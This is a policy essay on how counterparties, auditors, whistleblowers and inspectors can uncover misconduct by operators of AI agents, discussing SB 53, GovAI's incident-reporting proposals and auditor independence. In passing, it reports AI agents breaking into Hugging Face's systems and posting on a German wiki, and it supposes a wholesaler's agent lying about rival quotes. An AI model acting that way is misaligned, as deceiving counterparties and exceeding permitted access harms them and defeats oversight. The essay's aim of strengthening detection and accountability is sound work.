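Outsiders can reduce an operator's reward for ignorance only if they find misconduct that the operator hasn't already found. The table compares four ways they might do so.

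| Who finds the misconduct | Who pays | Access needed | How the operator could weaken it | Can it expose wrongs that the operator never looked for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterparties | The counterparty | Its own messages and records | Conceal who runs the agent | Yes |
| Auditors and investigators | Usually the operator | Logs, models, internal documents and staff | Limit the scope, or choose a lenient auditor | Yes, if they see the original logs |
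| Whistleblowers | The employee, who risks a job, and anyone who offers a reward | What the employee already knows | Tell fewer employees | Rarely |
| Inspectors, before any known harm | The regulator or marketplace, perhaps from fees | The monitoring system and a sample of logs | Prepare the system for the visit | Yes |

Counterparties don't need the operator's permission to investigate, but they may not think it worthwhile. Suppose a supplier believes that one quote in twenty is false, and a check costs €500 and always reveals the truth. If the supplier can recover only its €8,000 loss, a check is worth €400 on average, so the supplier won't investigate. If it receives the whole €20,000 forfeit, a check is worth €1,000 on average.

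Suppliers could also compare the messages they received from the wholesaler's agent. Exchanging prices with competitors might break competition law, so it would be safer for the marketplace to make the comparison. If the agent claimed that a rival had offered cardboard boxes for €2 each, the marketplace could check whether anyone had made that offer on its platform. The wholesaler could defeat this check by having its agent claim that the offer was made outside the platform.

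Victims may discover a wrong without learning who is responsible, as Hugging Face did. A marketplace could require every agent to sign its messages with its operator's identity. This requirement would be harder to enforce on the open internet, where an agent can use stolen credentials or another company's computers.

California also accepts incident reports from the public through a confidential portal, which Cal OES describes in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review developers' reports but only permits it to review those from the public, although outsiders were the first to discover several of the 2026 incidents.

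### Auditors and incident investigators

An outside auditor can examine evidence that counterparties never see. Brundage and colleagues argue that public disclosure can't replace auditing, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They also expect outsiders to distrust companies that check their own work. They propose that auditors verify leading AI developers' safety claims and examine each company as a whole, including models used only internally. Their January 2026 proposal anticipated the problem at Hugging Face six months later, which involved a model that had never been released.

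Auditors would need access to models' inner workings, training processes, records of how the company uses its computers, governance records and staff. To protect trade secrets, some auditors could examine sensitive material on the company's premises under strict confidentiality agreements. Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change, since an update to the AI system can make an audit misleading within days.

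The company being audited often pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. In the meantime, they recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. A marketplace could go further by charging every operator a fee and assigning the auditors itself.

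The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how a company can openly allow an outside review but limit what it covers. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigated with OpenAI's permission. Mission Local reports that they could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. They could therefore describe in detail what the agents had done, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner, which is the main thing an adjudicator would need to know to enforce a duty to monitor.

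In September, the research organization GovAI proposed reforms that would make such investigations less dependent on a company's goodwill. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, hacked companies and government testers. None of them became public through a mandatory report, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. The brief makes seven recommendations:

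1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbors that reward early and candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

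The third and fifth recommendations depend on each other, because investigators can't reconstruct an incident from deleted logs. Tracing agents would increase the chance that victims identify the operator, which makes staying silent riskier. Admitting a near miss should cost a company relatively little, since there is usually no victim to compensate. But a near miss can also show that the company had been warned, and Hoefer notes that a candid report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what a company knew and when. This is presumably why GovAI wants to test safe harbors alongside the broader duties.

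These proposals would still leave gaps in detection. An independent investigation starts only after someone has noticed an incident, so it can't by itself reveal incidents that no one noticed. And a company that must pay for an investigation of every serious incident has another reason not to detect incidents. Funding investigations through a fee on all developers would avoid this problem.

### Employees who speak up

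Employees often know about misconduct long before outsiders do. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of employees who qualify.

A protected employee may report evidence of a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and, in most cases, share the complaints with their directors every quarter. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

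These protections don't cover disclosures to journalists, so they wouldn't have helped the employees who told Reuters about the wiki incident. They also don't cover misconduct as minor as a false quote. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law if they report violations of SB 53.

SB 53 also offers no reward for reporting. A marketplace could give employees a share of each forfeit, but 30% would be only €6,000 for one lie and at most €15,000 for the whole €50,000 stake. Few people would risk their job for that. A reward for each proven lie could also tempt an employee to delay reporting until the agent had told several more. Rewards make more sense when the penalties are much larger, as they are under the EU's law.

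Whistleblowing can also discourage a company from looking for misconduct. Suppose reading the logs gives the wholesaler's staff enough information to report a lie, which raises the chance of discovery from one in ten to one in two. Hiding the lie then costs €10,000 on average, so a 50% discount is enough to make the wholesaler report it. But if nobody reads the logs, the staff don't learn of the lie, and it still costs only €2,000 on average. The wholesaler might also have an outside lawyer review the logs and keep the findings confidential, much as some companies do after a data breach. Whistleblowers are therefore most useful when the operator has a separate duty to check for misconduct, because they can also report a failure to check.

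### Inspection before anyone complains

A regulator or marketplace could inspect an operator without waiting for a complaint. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits of leading AI companies' safety practices. Its successor, SB 53, instead requires large developers to explain how they use outside assessors. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended outside evaluation along with incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

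Besides checking that a monitoring system works, inspectors can find misconduct directly by reading a random sample of logs. In the example of the fault that recurs for a year, outsiders catch 2% of the wrongs. If inspectors read one in ten of the agent's negotiations and recognize every wrong they see, the chance of detecting each wrong rises to about 12%. An operator that never looks for misconduct would then expect to pay about 14 forfeits instead of 2.4. One that finds and fixes the fault after a month would expect to pay between 5 and 6, even if its records expose half of the first 10 wrongs. Looking for misconduct would then save the operator money even without a discount or immunity.

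This approach is expensive if people have to read thousands of negotiations, and it works only if the inspectors choose the sample from a complete list. An operator that chose the logs itself could leave out the suspicious ones. It could also conduct some negotiations through another account. The marketplace could prevent omissions by using its own records of negotiations, but it couldn't see deals made elsewhere.

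### Whether outsiders can be independent

A serious objection is that outsiders depend on AI companies for access and expertise. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. An assessor that wants to be invited back also has a reason to accept restrictions, even if it reports honestly on everything it is allowed to examine.

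The pool of experts is small, too. Some contributors to *Trust but Verify* have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, and another has joined the California office that receives incident reports. Such moves can give a regulator knowledge it badly needs, but the prospect of them can also make an expert reluctant to offend a future employer. Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate AI systems.

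Government inspectors wouldn't necessarily be independent either. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports concerns about the Commerce Department's AI safety centre after officials there were asked to report informally to a White House office. A government that wants its country's AI companies to succeed may also have reasons to overlook a problem.

Legal rights of access would make investigators less dependent on companies' cooperation, since a company couldn't punish a critical investigator by refusing to cooperate next time. Arnold and Llerena recommend giving authorities investigative powers because authorities often won't know what to ask for until after an incident. The authorities would still need people who can interpret what they obtain.

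Some outsiders can detect misconduct without access to the operator's systems. Hugging Face detected the break-in from its own records, and independent researchers found the agents' posts on the German wiki. But this evidence showed only what the agents had done on Hugging Face's systems and the wiki, not how many warnings OpenAI had received or what its staff had done about them.
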